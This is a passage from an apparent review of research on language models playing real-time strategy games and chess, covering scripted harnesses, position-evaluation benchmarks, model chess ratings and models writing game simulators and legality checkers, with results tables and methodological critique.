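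Grok 4.6 often did almost nothing. In one match it issued six batches of orders in 43 minutes and never built a combat unit. Slow thinking cannot fully explain this, because Grok wrote only 11,138 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning in that match, which would take about nine minutes even at a slow 20 tokens per second. Swerdlow describes such games as failures to keep observing and acting.

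Swerdlow concludes that no agent played above beginner level, and that a human beginner could have won every game with a photon rush, an early attack with cannon towers. This is one person's judgement from watching the matches. It is plausible given the agents' faults, but untested, because the agents played only each other. Astra's 18 wins make it the best of this group, but they don't show whether it could beat Steamhammer or even the game's built-in AI.

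### Plans from the model, moves from scripts

Most researchers work around the delay by using the model only for decisions that don't have to be made quickly, such as what to build and when to attack. Human-written scripts carry out these decisions at full speed and keep following the previous plan until the model produces a new one.

TextStarCraft II, the environment that Ma and colleagues built for their 2024 study, is an early example. The model chooses commands such as "train 5 Probes" or "attack enemy base" from a list, and scripts decide where buildings go and what the soldiers shoot. To save time, the harness condenses several observations into one summary, asks the model for several commands at once and queues them. Against StarCraft II's built-in AI at difficulty level 5 of 10, GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11 and Claude 2.1 won 3.

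The researchers also trained a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, tiny even at the time, on records of GPT-3.5's games. It won 8 of 20 games against level 5, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 12, and chance could easily account for the gap. The small models they trained mostly mass-produced Stalkers, a standard Protoss soldier, which a short fixed script could also do. In live games against people, the small Qwen won all ten against a newcomer and five of ten against a Gold league player, but lost all twenty against a grandmaster and a professional.

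Still, the choice of commands mattered. Using the same scripts, GPT-3.5 won 50% of games against level 5 with one prompt and none with another. Against level 4, it won 84% and 12.5%. The weaker prompt, as printed, asks only for an analysis of the game. The stronger one also asks for advice on units, economy and technology, and then for specific commands from the list. So the scripts need sensible commands to beat level 5, but these results don't show whether a model has to supply them. One good sequence, written by a person and used in every game, might also have worked.

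*LLM Driven RTS Doctrine* describes Vimy, a program that plays OpenRA, an open-source version of the strategy game Red Alert. The model's role in Vimy is even smaller, and it never gives an order. It receives the state of the game, a count of losses and a general instruction in plain English, such as to defend and invest in technology. It replies with a "doctrine" of 14 weights between 0 and 1, three sizes for attack groups and four lists of preferred units. A compiler, an ordinary hand-written program, then turns the doctrine into rules.

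For instance, the weight for infantry sets the maximum number of basic infantry, from 8 at weight 0 to 20 at weight 1. A weight of 0.6 gives 8 + 0.6 × 12 = 15.2, which the compiler rounds down to 15. The resulting rule trains another soldier whenever a barracks has an empty queue and the player has at least 100 in cash and fewer than 15 basic infantry. Other weights work as switches. The weight for vehicles adds rules for a factory and basic vehicles above 0.1, for siege vehicles above 0.2 and for a repair depot above 0.3. The program checks all the rules on every tick and swaps in a new set when the model sends a new doctrine.

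Vimy is a heuristic bot whose settings a model adjusts during the game. It can play without the model because it starts with basic rules for building a base, training infantry and defending. Its developer writes that it works well enough against the built-in AI "to produce interesting matches" but gives no win rates for either the full system or the basic rules alone.

### Several models at different speeds

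*STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) leaves more of the game to models. It also plays Red Alert in OpenRA, and it uses the model GLM-5.1 in three roles. A strategic agent sets priorities, a logistics agent handles construction and production, and a tactical agent commands the troops. They run at different speeds and do not wait for one another. While the strategic agent works on a decision, the other two follow its last instructions and continue to respond to new events. A slow strategic decision therefore does not hold up the defence of the base, although the tactical agent still takes time to respond.

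After each match, a fourth agent reviews the record and writes or revises "experience cards", which the strategic agent receives in later games. One card applies when the base can train infantry and has fewer than six. It recommends a small mixed group, such as three riflemen and three rocket soldiers, and advises keeping at least 500 in cash and pausing below 300. Many of a heuristic bot's rules look similar, but a model wrote this card and a model decides how closely to follow it.

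STRATA played 80 matches against OpenRA's "Normal" AI and ended up with 16 cards. Tian and colleagues then tested it in 20 new matches. It won three of ten without the cards and all ten with them, and matches with the cards were about a quarter shorter on average. If the cards made no difference, a gap in wins that wide would appear in only about 3 of 1,000 such comparisons.

The cards therefore almost certainly helped, at least in this setting. But the researchers tested STRATA on one map, with one random seed, and against the same opponent it had practised against. The cards may be as specialised as the striker plan that GPT-5.6 Luna learned against a single bot in TextCraft. The researchers also ran ten matches against an AI that attacks early and ten against one that defends. They report how the cards changed, but not how many of these matches STRATA won.

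### Shortening the delay itself

Another approach is to make the model answer faster. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, March 2026) presents SEMA, which plays StarCraft II with the open model Qwen3-next-80b and speeds it up by showing it less of the game state. The full observation has 105 values, such as resources and numbers of units, and a first filter keeps 33. A program then links values that have changed at the same time, with a stronger link the more both have changed. It removes up to ten values whose loss would change the structure of this network least. In full games, the model reads about 2,900 tokens per decision, compared with 12,000 or more for a single model without this filter, and answers in 0.5 to 1 second.

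Two more agents support the one that gives orders. Before a decision, one looks up what the system did in the most similar past situation. The other reviews each finished game and writes advice for the next.

The researchers tested SEMA and five other kinds of player in small battles and in full games on four maps. The table below leaves out the one that acted at random. The opponent in the full games was the built-in AI at "Very Easy" and "Easy", the lowest two of its ten levels. HIMA is an earlier system with several agents.

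| Player | 3 against 3 | 8 against 8 | 25 against 25 | Full games, Very Easy | Full games, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 50% | 46% | 55% | 58–63% | 53–59% |
| Single model | 40% | 32% | 34% | 71–75% | 69–73% |
| TextStarCraft II method | 56% | 44% | 38% | 83–87% | 80–83% |
| HIMA | 66% | 54% | 10% | 90–100% | 85–94% |
| SEMA | 88% | 70% | 68% | 100% | 94–100% |

The single model did worse than the rules in all three small battles and better in the full games. This would be expected given the delay, because a small battle is over in seconds and depends on controlling individual soldiers, while a full game leaves more time and rewards planning.

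SEMA's own results fit the same explanation. Without the filter, the response time in the three-against-three battle rose from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds and the win rate fell from 88% to 50%. A battle that SEMA won took about ten seconds, enough for about 20 decisions at the faster speed but only seven at the slower one. The filter also removes a lot of irrelevant detail from the model's input, so the delay may not account for the whole drop.

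The comparison with rules is much less informative than it looks, because a rule-based player that loses about two games in five to a "Very Easy" opponent is a poor stand-in for a good heuristic bot. SEMA's near-perfect record also comes from levels that GPT-3.5 had already beaten in every game in 2024, using the TextStarCraft II method with the better prompt. The same method won only 80% to 87% of games in the SEMA study, so its win rate evidently depends a good deal on the model, the maps and the set-up. The exact percentages also call for some caution. The researchers say they ran 50 trials per map, but many of the win rates are odd-numbered percentages, which 50 games can produce only if some draws count as half a win.

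### How much the scripts contribute

The direct way to measure the model's contribution would be to keep the scripts, replace the model with a fixed plan or a random choice among the same commands, and compare win rates. The experiments on TextStarCraft II vary the model and the prompt but do not include this test. Tian and colleagues removed STRATA's cards, and the SEMA researchers removed the filter and each supporting agent in turn, but both kept a model giving the orders. The test would be easiest to run on Vimy, since its basic rules already work alone.

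The SEMA study's closest thing to such a test is a random player, which won none of its full games. If it chose from the same commands as SEMA, the commands alone aren't enough to win. This is a weak comparison, though, because a fixed plan written by someone who knows the game would do far better than random choices.

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's games with and without help from a model. Twelve players each played three ordinary games against level 6 of StarCraft II's built-in AI, and three with a model that suggested strategies and a script that carried them out. The researchers report better decisions with the assistant, especially among novices. But the ordinary games lacked both the model and the script, and a novice may benefit greatly from a script that controls the army.

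The evidence that the harness as a whole matters is clearer. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses Beyond All Reason, a game with much larger armies than StarCraft II, and pauses it whenever the model is thinking, so the delay doesn't affect the comparison. Under matched settings, the researchers' own harness still outperformed the existing ones they compared it with.

Their harness lets the model sort its units into groups and give each group a branching plan. The model can tell a group to move somewhere and to switch to another command when a condition holds, such as a change in the group's state. Groups fight automatically when they meet an enemy, and certain critical events prompt the model to make a new plan early. With a harness like this, a single answer can direct a group for a long time, so a high win rate may owe as much to the harness's designers as to the model.

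*Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result against a scripted bot among these systems. Its model plays MicroRTS (µRTS), a simplified strategy game used for research. Every 100 game steps, the model writes a plan made up of skills such as "harvest the minerals at this location" or "produce a worker to the north". Hand-written functions carry out each skill and recalculate the moves at every step. With GPT-4o and no example plans, the system outperformed 80% of the bots it faced. With Qwen2-72B and two examples of good plans, it outperformed CoacAI, a scripted bot that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition, according to RTS Arena.

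CoacAI is a much stronger opponent than a "Very Easy" built-in AI. But people wrote the skills and the two examples, so the result shows that a model combined with hand-written code can beat a strong heuristic bot. By 2023, a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, had won the same competition, so CoacAI was no longer the game's top standard.

### The MicroRTS LLM competition

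CoacAI is also the last of six opponents in the MicroRTS LLM Competition, part of the 2026 IEEE WCCI conference. Each entry plays the bots in a fixed order of difficulty and is eliminated after its first loss. The order is RandomBiasedAI, HeavyRush, LightRush, WorkerRush, Tiamat and CoacAI. RandomBiasedAI acts largely at random, and the three "Rush" bots each mass-produce one type of unit and attack. Each entry plays on two maps, one of 8 by 8 squares and one of 16 by 16, and its final score, from 0 to 100, is the average of its scores on both.

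An entry can get a fairly high score without beating a strong bot. MicroRTS's *How to Submit Your Agent* includes a sample results file, meant only to show the format, in which an entry receives 69 points after beating the first four bots and losing to Tiamat.

The rules let entrants decide how much their program uses a language model during play, if at all, despite the competition's name. An entry is a Java program, which the game calls on every tick to get orders. The program may pass the state to a model each time, consult one occasionally, or never use one. Entrants state which provider's model their program uses, and "none" is a valid answer. An entry without a model is an ordinary bot. If a coding agent wrote it, the task resembles StarSkirmish, where models have one hour to write a StarCraft bot.

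Programs that do consult a model usually cannot use a strong one in the official matches. The organisers run the matches on their own server with the models available there, currently Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Entrants may publish results with a model of their choice, but the organisers do not verify these and keep them apart from the official scores. An official score is therefore very weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, and may mostly reflect the quality of the Java code. Entrants could easily measure how much the model contributes, however, by submitting the same program twice, once with a model and once with a fixed plan in place of the calls to it.

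## Tests of whether models can judge a position

Researchers test position evaluation by asking a model which player has the better position, by how much, or which move is best. They grade the answer against a strong engine's evaluation or the results of many games that strong players or programs play from that position.

Chess suits these tests because its engines are far stronger than any human, so their evaluations make good reference answers. Testers mostly use the engine Stockfish and usually give the model the position in FEN, a line of text that lists the pieces row by row and shows whose turn it is.

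### Ways to score an answer

Engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means White's advantage is worth about one pawn, and −300 means Black's is worth about a knight or a bishop. If the engine gives +150 and the model gives −50, the model's error is 200 centipawns. Testers score moves by centipawn loss, so a move that takes a player from +80 to +20 loses 60.

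How much a loss of 300 centipawns matters depends on the position. Going from +100 to −200 turns a good position into a bad one, while a player who goes from +1,200 to +900 should still win. *LLM CHESS* (2025) therefore grades moves by how much they reduce the estimated chance of winning. A blunder reduces it by 30 percentage points, a mistake by 20 and an inaccuracy by 10.

Rank correlation measures whether an evaluator puts positions in the right order. Suppose the engine scores five positions at −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400, and a model scores them at −50, −80, 0, 30 and 60. Only the two worst positions are the wrong way round. If d is the difference between a position's two ranks and n is the number of positions, Spearman's formula gives

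ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The model's average error is still 196 centipawns, because it underrates every large advantage. For choosing a move, the order matters more than the size of the numbers, since a player simply picks the move that leads to the best-rated position.

Calibration applies to evaluators that give probabilities. Suppose a model gives White a 70% chance of winning in each of 100 positions. The model is well calibrated if White wins about 70 of them and overconfident if White wins only 55. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good judgement. If White wins half the games in a set, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless for telling winning positions from losing ones.

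### How far the models are from the engine

In November 2025, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models for centipawn scores and compared them with Stockfish's, which came from a search about ten half-moves deep. (A half-move is one move by one player.) Each set had 500 positions or pairs of positions, and the table gives the average error in centipawns:

| Model | Early positions from real games | Positions after random moves | Positions without pawns | Average of five sets |
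|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 114 | 340 | 453 | 330 |
| GPT-5.1 | 112 | 340 | 620 | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 130 | 361 | 686 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 189 | 384 | 729 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 624 | 970 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 533 | 609 | 1,340 | 736 |

In positions from real games, the best models were off by little more than a pawn. These positions came from the first 8 to 20 half-moves, when the two sides are often nearly level, so an evaluator that always answered 0 might also have done well. In stranger positions, the error was usually three pawns or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, came fifth.

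Another set, closer to what a player needs, consists of pairs of positions one move apart whose Stockfish scores differ by at least 80 centipawns. GPT-5.1 did best, but it still misjudged the size of the change by 298 centipawns on average. An evaluator with errors that large could easily prefer a bad move to a good one.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) used multiple-choice questions. For each of 500 positions, a model had to pick Stockfish's score from −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400. Each score was the correct answer for 100 positions, so random guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5, the best of the 15 models overall, got 40% with thinking switched on.

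That is clearly better than chance, but a model that always identified which side was ahead and recognised level positions would score 60% even if it guessed whether each advantage was 200 or 400. So GPT-5 was probably often wrong about who was ahead, or whether anyone was, unless it consistently underrated advantages. The scoring can't distinguish these cases because choosing 200 when the answer is 400 counts the same as choosing −400.

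### Four kinds of failure

A model may give a bad answer because it misreads the board, proposes an illegal move, misses a short sequence of captures and threats, or misjudges a quiet position. In a quiet position, nothing immediate decides the game, so the players must weigh long-term advantages.

The easiest way to isolate misreading is to change how a position looks without changing who is winning. Hu and colleagues rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees and kept only the pairs that Stockfish scored nearly the same. No model scored the two boards within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs. Poor judgement alone would not explain this, because a model that judged badly but consistently would give both boards the same wrong score. In 818 cases, a model refused to evaluate the rotated board because it counted more than one king on one side, although each side had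 exactly one.

The models seem to read boards much better when the pieces stand where they usually do. On early positions from real games, GPT-5.1's score changed by only 48 centipawns on average when the researchers replaced the FEN with a plain list of pieces and squares. Wen and colleagues added such a list to their questions, and overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of their 50 tasks asks for this list, but that can explain at most about three points of the gain. Misreading the board was therefore a considerable part of the problem for these two weak models.

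Illegal moves are simple to count, and Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, counted them in positions of increasing strangeness. They asked for the best move in 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by 20 random half-moves, and 500 with pieces on random squares. They capped the loss at 1,000 centipawns and gave every illegal move the full 1,000. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 both ran at their lowest reasoning settings:

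| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

With these figures we can separate the loss from illegal moves from the loss from bad legal ones. On the random boards, illegal moves account for 516 of Gemini's 729 centipawns. After random moves, they account for 82 of 207, and Gemini's legal moves lost about 136 centipawns each, more than a pawn. Claude did not write a move in valid notation in 14.4% of its answers, and these made up nearly half of its answers that counted as illegal.

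A tester can rule out illegal moves by listing the legal ones in the prompt. *LLM agents and chess puzzles*, by the blogger kosti, did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, in a position where White can force checkmate in two moves. Claude won only one of ten attempts, even though the opponent moved at random. In one attempt, it moved a bishop next to the enemy king, mistaking this for check. It also tended to assume that the opponent would reply badly.

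Puzzles test short calculations rather than fine judgement, because each has a single best move. Wen and colleagues used 900 puzzles with solutions shorter than six half-moves and checked only the first move. This was the hardest of their five categories, with an average score of 17.4%. But a model can also fail a puzzle because it misreads the board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) uses an engine and other tools to check models' chess commentary. It traces many false tactical claims, such as threats that don't exist, to a wrong picture of the position.

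Puzzle results are most informative when the tester also measures whether the model can read the board and make legal moves. GPT-5 correctly answered 97% of ChessQA's questions about the board and the rules, so most of its mistakes in other categories must have other causes. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) also separates these skills, recording for each of 200 endgame puzzles whether the model's move is legal, whether it matches the solution, and how Stockfish rates it.

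ChessQA's position test comes closest to measuring how well a model judges a position separately from how well it spots tactics. It leaves out positions with a forced checkmate, but a score of +400 may still depend on a short sequence of moves that wins a piece. A stricter test would use only positions where Stockfish's score stays about the same however far ahead the engine searches, so that a missed tactic could not explain a wrong answer.

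### Chess strength in November 2026

Newer models play much better chess than those in the tests above. The community site *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has models play one another and several chess programs of known strength. Models see the board and the moves so far, and lose the game if they make a second illegal attempt at the same move. In mid-November 2026, the ratings included these:

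| Player and thinking setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 | 100% |
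| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |

The site estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which is the level of a strong club player. The intervals are wide, so the order of the top models is uncertain, but their lead over GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 was the best model in ChessQA, where it scored 40% on position judgement. The best models of late 2026 would probably score well above that.

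Illegal moves have also become rare in normal games. At Astra's rate, a player making 40 moves per game would attempt an illegal move about once every five games. But games from the usual starting position don't test models on the strange boards where Pleiss and colleagues found most illegal moves.

### Poor judgement or poor calculation

The models' weak results have two competing explanations. They may lack the judgement to recognise what is good about a position, or they may recognise it well enough but be unable to work out what happens next, which a chess program does through search.

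The tests tend to mix judgement with search, because Stockfish's score is itself the result of looking ten half-moves ahead. A model that must answer at once has to guess what that search found, and even a player with excellent judgement would get some of those positions wrong.

The best evidence that language models lack judgement comes from Queen, a chess-playing language model that Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released in October 2026. Queen combines a small language model with a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network reads the board, and the language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has a rating of 2697, but without the network the language model's rating is 514, and it lost all 32 of its games.

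So a language model can play very well when something else evaluates the positions. The comparison is limited, though, because Queen has only 4 billion parameters and leading general-purpose models may have learned much more about chess. Besides estimating who is ahead, the network has also learned which moves are promising, which replaces a good deal of calculation.

Queen is less reliable when it has to predict how the game will continue. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), the paper on Queen, tested it on 1,000 ordinary positions. Its first move was free of mistakes in 97.1% of them, but the whole predicted sequence was free of mistakes in only 66.6%. Some drop is inevitable because each additional move is another chance for a mistake. At 93% accuracy per move, a sequence of five moves is entirely correct about 70% of the time.

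ChessQA offers weaker evidence that models lack judgement. GPT-5 wrote an average of 14,823 tokens per position-judgement question, more than it wrote per puzzle, but got only 40% right. If too little time to calculate were its only problem, that much thinking should have helped more.

However, thinking greatly improves the moves models choose. Pleiss and colleagues compared GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort. With moderate effort, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 centipawns in well-known openings, from about 490 to 72 after random moves, and from about 850 to 299 on random boards. Fewer illegal moves explain part of this improvement. The researchers suspect that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it remembers, because each 1,000 tokens brought a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar boards. But recall alone can hardly explain the drop from 490 to 72, because the model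 had almost certainly never seen those positions.

The ratings from November 2026 support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at its minimal thinking setting, below a player that moves at random, and 1866 at medium. Its knowledge of chess is the same at both settings, so the difference must come from what it works out before it moves. Thinking doesn't help every model this much. GPT-5.5 is rated between 378 and 523 at all four of its thinking settings, and its rating is not best at the highest setting.

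Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to judge positions reasonably well but play very poorly. Its evaluations without thinking came closest to Stockfish's in the study by Hu and colleagues, but its chess rating without thinking is 107. Illegal moves account for some of the low rating, since only 91% of its first attempts were legal and a second illegal attempt loses the game. Its low error on early positions may be partly because those positions were nearly level.

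Calculation seems to have been a larger obstacle than judgement in ordinary chess positions, and the best models have partly overcome it. They reach club level by calculating in their written reasoning, without a search program, so it is no longer true, at least in chess, that language models need one to look ahead. It is less clear how well they judge positions, because the tests of judgement used older models, mostly with reasoning off or set low.

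A more direct experiment would use a model's evaluations in a search program and measure how well the program plays. Hu and colleagues cite work by Schultz and colleagues in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level. But search also improves players with a crude evaluation, such as a count of the pieces. To show that the model judges positions well, researchers would have to run the same search with the piece count and compare the results.

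### What carries over to games with many units

Some of the methods would work in StarCraft or µRTS almost unchanged. On a symmetrical map, a tester could swap everything the two players own. A model that gave Blue a 70% chance of winning before the swap should give Blue 30% afterwards. The test needs no reference answer, and it would expose a model that reacts more to names or coordinates than to the position.

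Reference answers are harder to get for StarCraft, which has no equivalent of Stockfish. A tester could save a position and let two good bots play it out 100 times to estimate the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. But this measures how well those bots handle the position. If they are bad at raiding, an army well placed for a raid will look weaker than it is.

Fog of war makes exact scores less meaningful. Two positions can look identical to Blue even though Red has a hidden army in only one of them. The best possible answer is then a probability, so calibration is a better measure for these games than centipawn error. Judging a position also includes guessing what the opponent has, which chess doesn't test.

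In most positions, the side with more soldiers and workers is probably ahead, so a model could do well just by counting them. To show whether a model can judge positions better than a simple formula, a test must include some where the count is misleading, such as one where two armies are equal in size but one is split in half.

Chess results are a poor guide to these games. Misreading the board was a serious problem in some chess tests, but models that took the TextCraft reading quiz answered nearly every question correctly. Models also rank differently in chess and TextCraft. Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of the best models at chess, with a rating of 2037 after 60 games at its medium setting, but it came tenth in the TextCraft tournament. Claude Fable 5.1 came second in that tournament but has a chess rating of only 1164. That rating is based on just four games, all lost, but even the top of its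 95% interval, 1714, is far below Gemini's rating.

Even a model with excellent judgement would be too slow to use directly in a search. If it took five seconds per position, evaluating 10,000 positions one after another for a single move would take about 14 hours. The practical alternative is to have the model write its judgement as code, in an evaluation function.

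## The same model as player and as programmer

Tournaments in which models play are hard to compare with contests between bots that models wrote, because the games, the opponents and usually the models differ. A few studies avoid this problem by having the same model both play a game and write a bot for it.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as both player and programmer in ten two-player games. As a player, Gemini read the rules and chose every move. As a programmer, it turned the same rules into a simulator, which a search program written by people used to choose moves. Gemini and the search program then played each other, 100 times with each side going first. By the researchers' count, the program beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games.

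### From a rulebook to a simulator

The process begins with five complete games of random moves. At every step, the system records the state of the game, what each player could see, the legal moves and any points awarded. Gemini receives these records and the rules in plain English, and writes a Python program that the researchers call a code world model. This is a forward model with functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, check whether the game is over and determine each player's points. For games with dice or cards, the program must also give the odds of each roll or deal.

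The first draft often contains mistakes, so the system turns the recorded steps into unit tests, small automatic checks of a program. Suppose X opens in the centre in a recorded game of tic-tac-toe. The test feeds the empty board and this move to Gemini's program, which must return a board with an X in the centre and list the other eight squares as legal moves. A crash also counts as a failure. When a test fails, Gemini receives the code and the error message and writes a new version. This continues until every test passes or the system reaches its limit of 500 attempts.

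The system keeps earlier versions as well as the latest one, and chooses which to repair next at random, with higher odds for versions that pass many tests or that Gemini has rarely tried to fix. This lets Gemini go back to an older version if a series of repairs doesn't help.

In games without hidden information, this worked almost perfectly. Gemini needed an average of two calls for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, about five for an invented chess variant and about 17 for backgammon. The researchers tested the finished simulators on 10,000 steps from 100 new games, and the simulators got at least 99.9% of the steps right in all five games. In gin rummy, the simulator still got only about three-quarters of new steps right after 500 calls, probably because scoring a hand takes several stages that depend on one another.

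Games with hidden cards need one more function, because search requires a complete state and a poker player doesn't know the opponent's hand. Gemini writes a function that guesses a full history of the game, including the deal, consistent with what the player has seen. The system tests a guess by replaying it in the simulator and checking that it produces the same observations. This test shows that the guess is possible, but not that it is likely.

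### How the search chooses a move

The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a running average of results for each move. Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches one that the search has not yet evaluated. To decide which move to follow, the usual version gives each one the score

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant, often about 1.41. The second term is large for moves with few tries. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move that averages 0.6 over 60 tries scores 0.6 + 0.39 = 0.99. A move that averages 0.5 over only 10 tries scores 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the search looks at that one next. As its tries add up, the bonus shrinks and the average decides.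 At the end, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often.

Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 of these simulations per move. In games with hidden information, each simulation starts from a new guess at the hidden state. If a player holds the King in a three-card game, the opponent has the Queen in some simulations and the Jack in others. The search pools the results because the player can't tell these cases apart.

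The search can estimate how good a new position is by finishing the game ten times with random moves and averaging the results, or by using an evaluation function that Gemini wrote. No one has correct scores to test such a function against, so Gemini writes several, and they compete in a tournament inside its own simulator. The tournament also shows whether the search does better without any of them.

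### Results against direct play

Seven of the ten games end in a win, a loss or a draw. A side forfeits if it submits an illegal move, crashes or fails to give a valid answer in time. Gemini did not receive a list of legal moves.

| Game | Hidden information | Program's wins–draws–losses | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Losses because the program forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | No | 200–0–0 | 200 | 0 |
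| Chess variant | No | 200–0–0 | 189 | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 200–0–0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe on a 6 by 6 board | No | 182–1–17 | 0 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (invented) | Yes | 166–8–26 | 16 | 0 |
| Hand of War (invented) | Yes | 68–14–118 | 16 | 50 |

The perfect scores in the first three rows have different causes. Gemini forfeited every backgammon game, so those results don't measure its strategy. In Connect Four, it almost always made legal moves but still lost every game.

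The other three games have hidden information and are scored in points. In a bargaining game, the program averaged about 8.9 points and Gemini about 4.0. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, the program broke even when it went first and won 1.55 points per game when it went second, but the results varied a lot. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited at least 99% of its games, and the program forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules.

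Hand of War is the only game that the researchers count as a defeat for the program. The program also lost 119 of 200 games to a player that chose legal moves at random, so Gemini's play wasn't the reason for the defeat. The fault was probably in Gemini's code, even though it had passed every test on the recorded games. When the researchers left the hidden information out of the records, Gemini wrote programs that did better, winning 95 games and losing 67 against its direct play. The researchers suspect that leaving this information out freed Gemini to describe the game more simply.

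### Code that only checks the moves

A model whose main problem is illegal moves doesn't need a full simulator. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash write a function that only checks whether a move is legal. In a Kaggle chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of Flash's losses. Murphy (2026), one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* that 84% of Flash's moves were legal in chess and 76% in Stratego. If each move had an independent 84% chance of being legal, Flash would get through its first ten moves without an illegal one in only about one game in six.

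During play, Flash proposes a move and its own code checks it. If the code rejects the move, Flash gets a warning and tries again. Flash develops this code through a repair loop like the one for simulators, except that the feedback comes from trying moves in the real game. Flash needed about 14.5 rounds of repair on average, and 64 for chess. In tests on 145 text games, including variants of the same game, every move the finished code accepted was legal.

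The researchers then ran 40 matches of each of 16 two-player games. With its checker, Flash won 64.8% of matches against Flash without one. It also won 56.3% against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. But Pro had no checker, and according to Murphy it also makes illegal moves in chess. A fair comparison would give both models a checker, and Pro might well win more matches than Flash.

In 16 one-player games, the researchers went further and had Flash write a program that chose every move itself, so that no model took part during play. The table gives the average reward:

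| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 0.635 |

The program's lead over GPT-5.2 with high thinking is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the program did better in three, and they tied in eight. But the program cost almost nothing to run, while the games with GPT-5.2 cost about $640 in total. The gap between Flash's program and Flash itself is much larger, and the comparison is direct because the same model is both programmer and player.

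That comparison still favours the programmer in one respect. Flash revised its program for up to 256 rounds and saw the reward each version earned, but it got no such practice as a player. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice. Practice also helped weak models in TextCraft when a teacher turned it into written advice.

### Legality, calculation and evaluation

Code can improve a model's results by preventing illegal moves, calculating further ahead, or judging positions better. Most of the headline results mix these effects, but some comparisons separate them.

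Flash still chooses every move when the checker is used, so any gain comes from preventing illegal moves. In the one-player games, the checker raised the average reward by 0.072, a little over a third of the 0.197 gap between Flash and its program. This share would probably be smaller for the leading models of late 2026, which almost always make legal moves in ordinary chess.

Connect Four isolates calculation fairly well, because Gemini forfeited only three of its 200 games and the program that beat it used no evaluation function, only random playouts to the end of the game. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the comparison with two small OpenAI models and 30 games each. GPT-5.4-mini made no illegal moves in Connect Four but lost 29 games to a search that used the model's own simulator. GPT-5-nano made two illegal moves and lost all 30.

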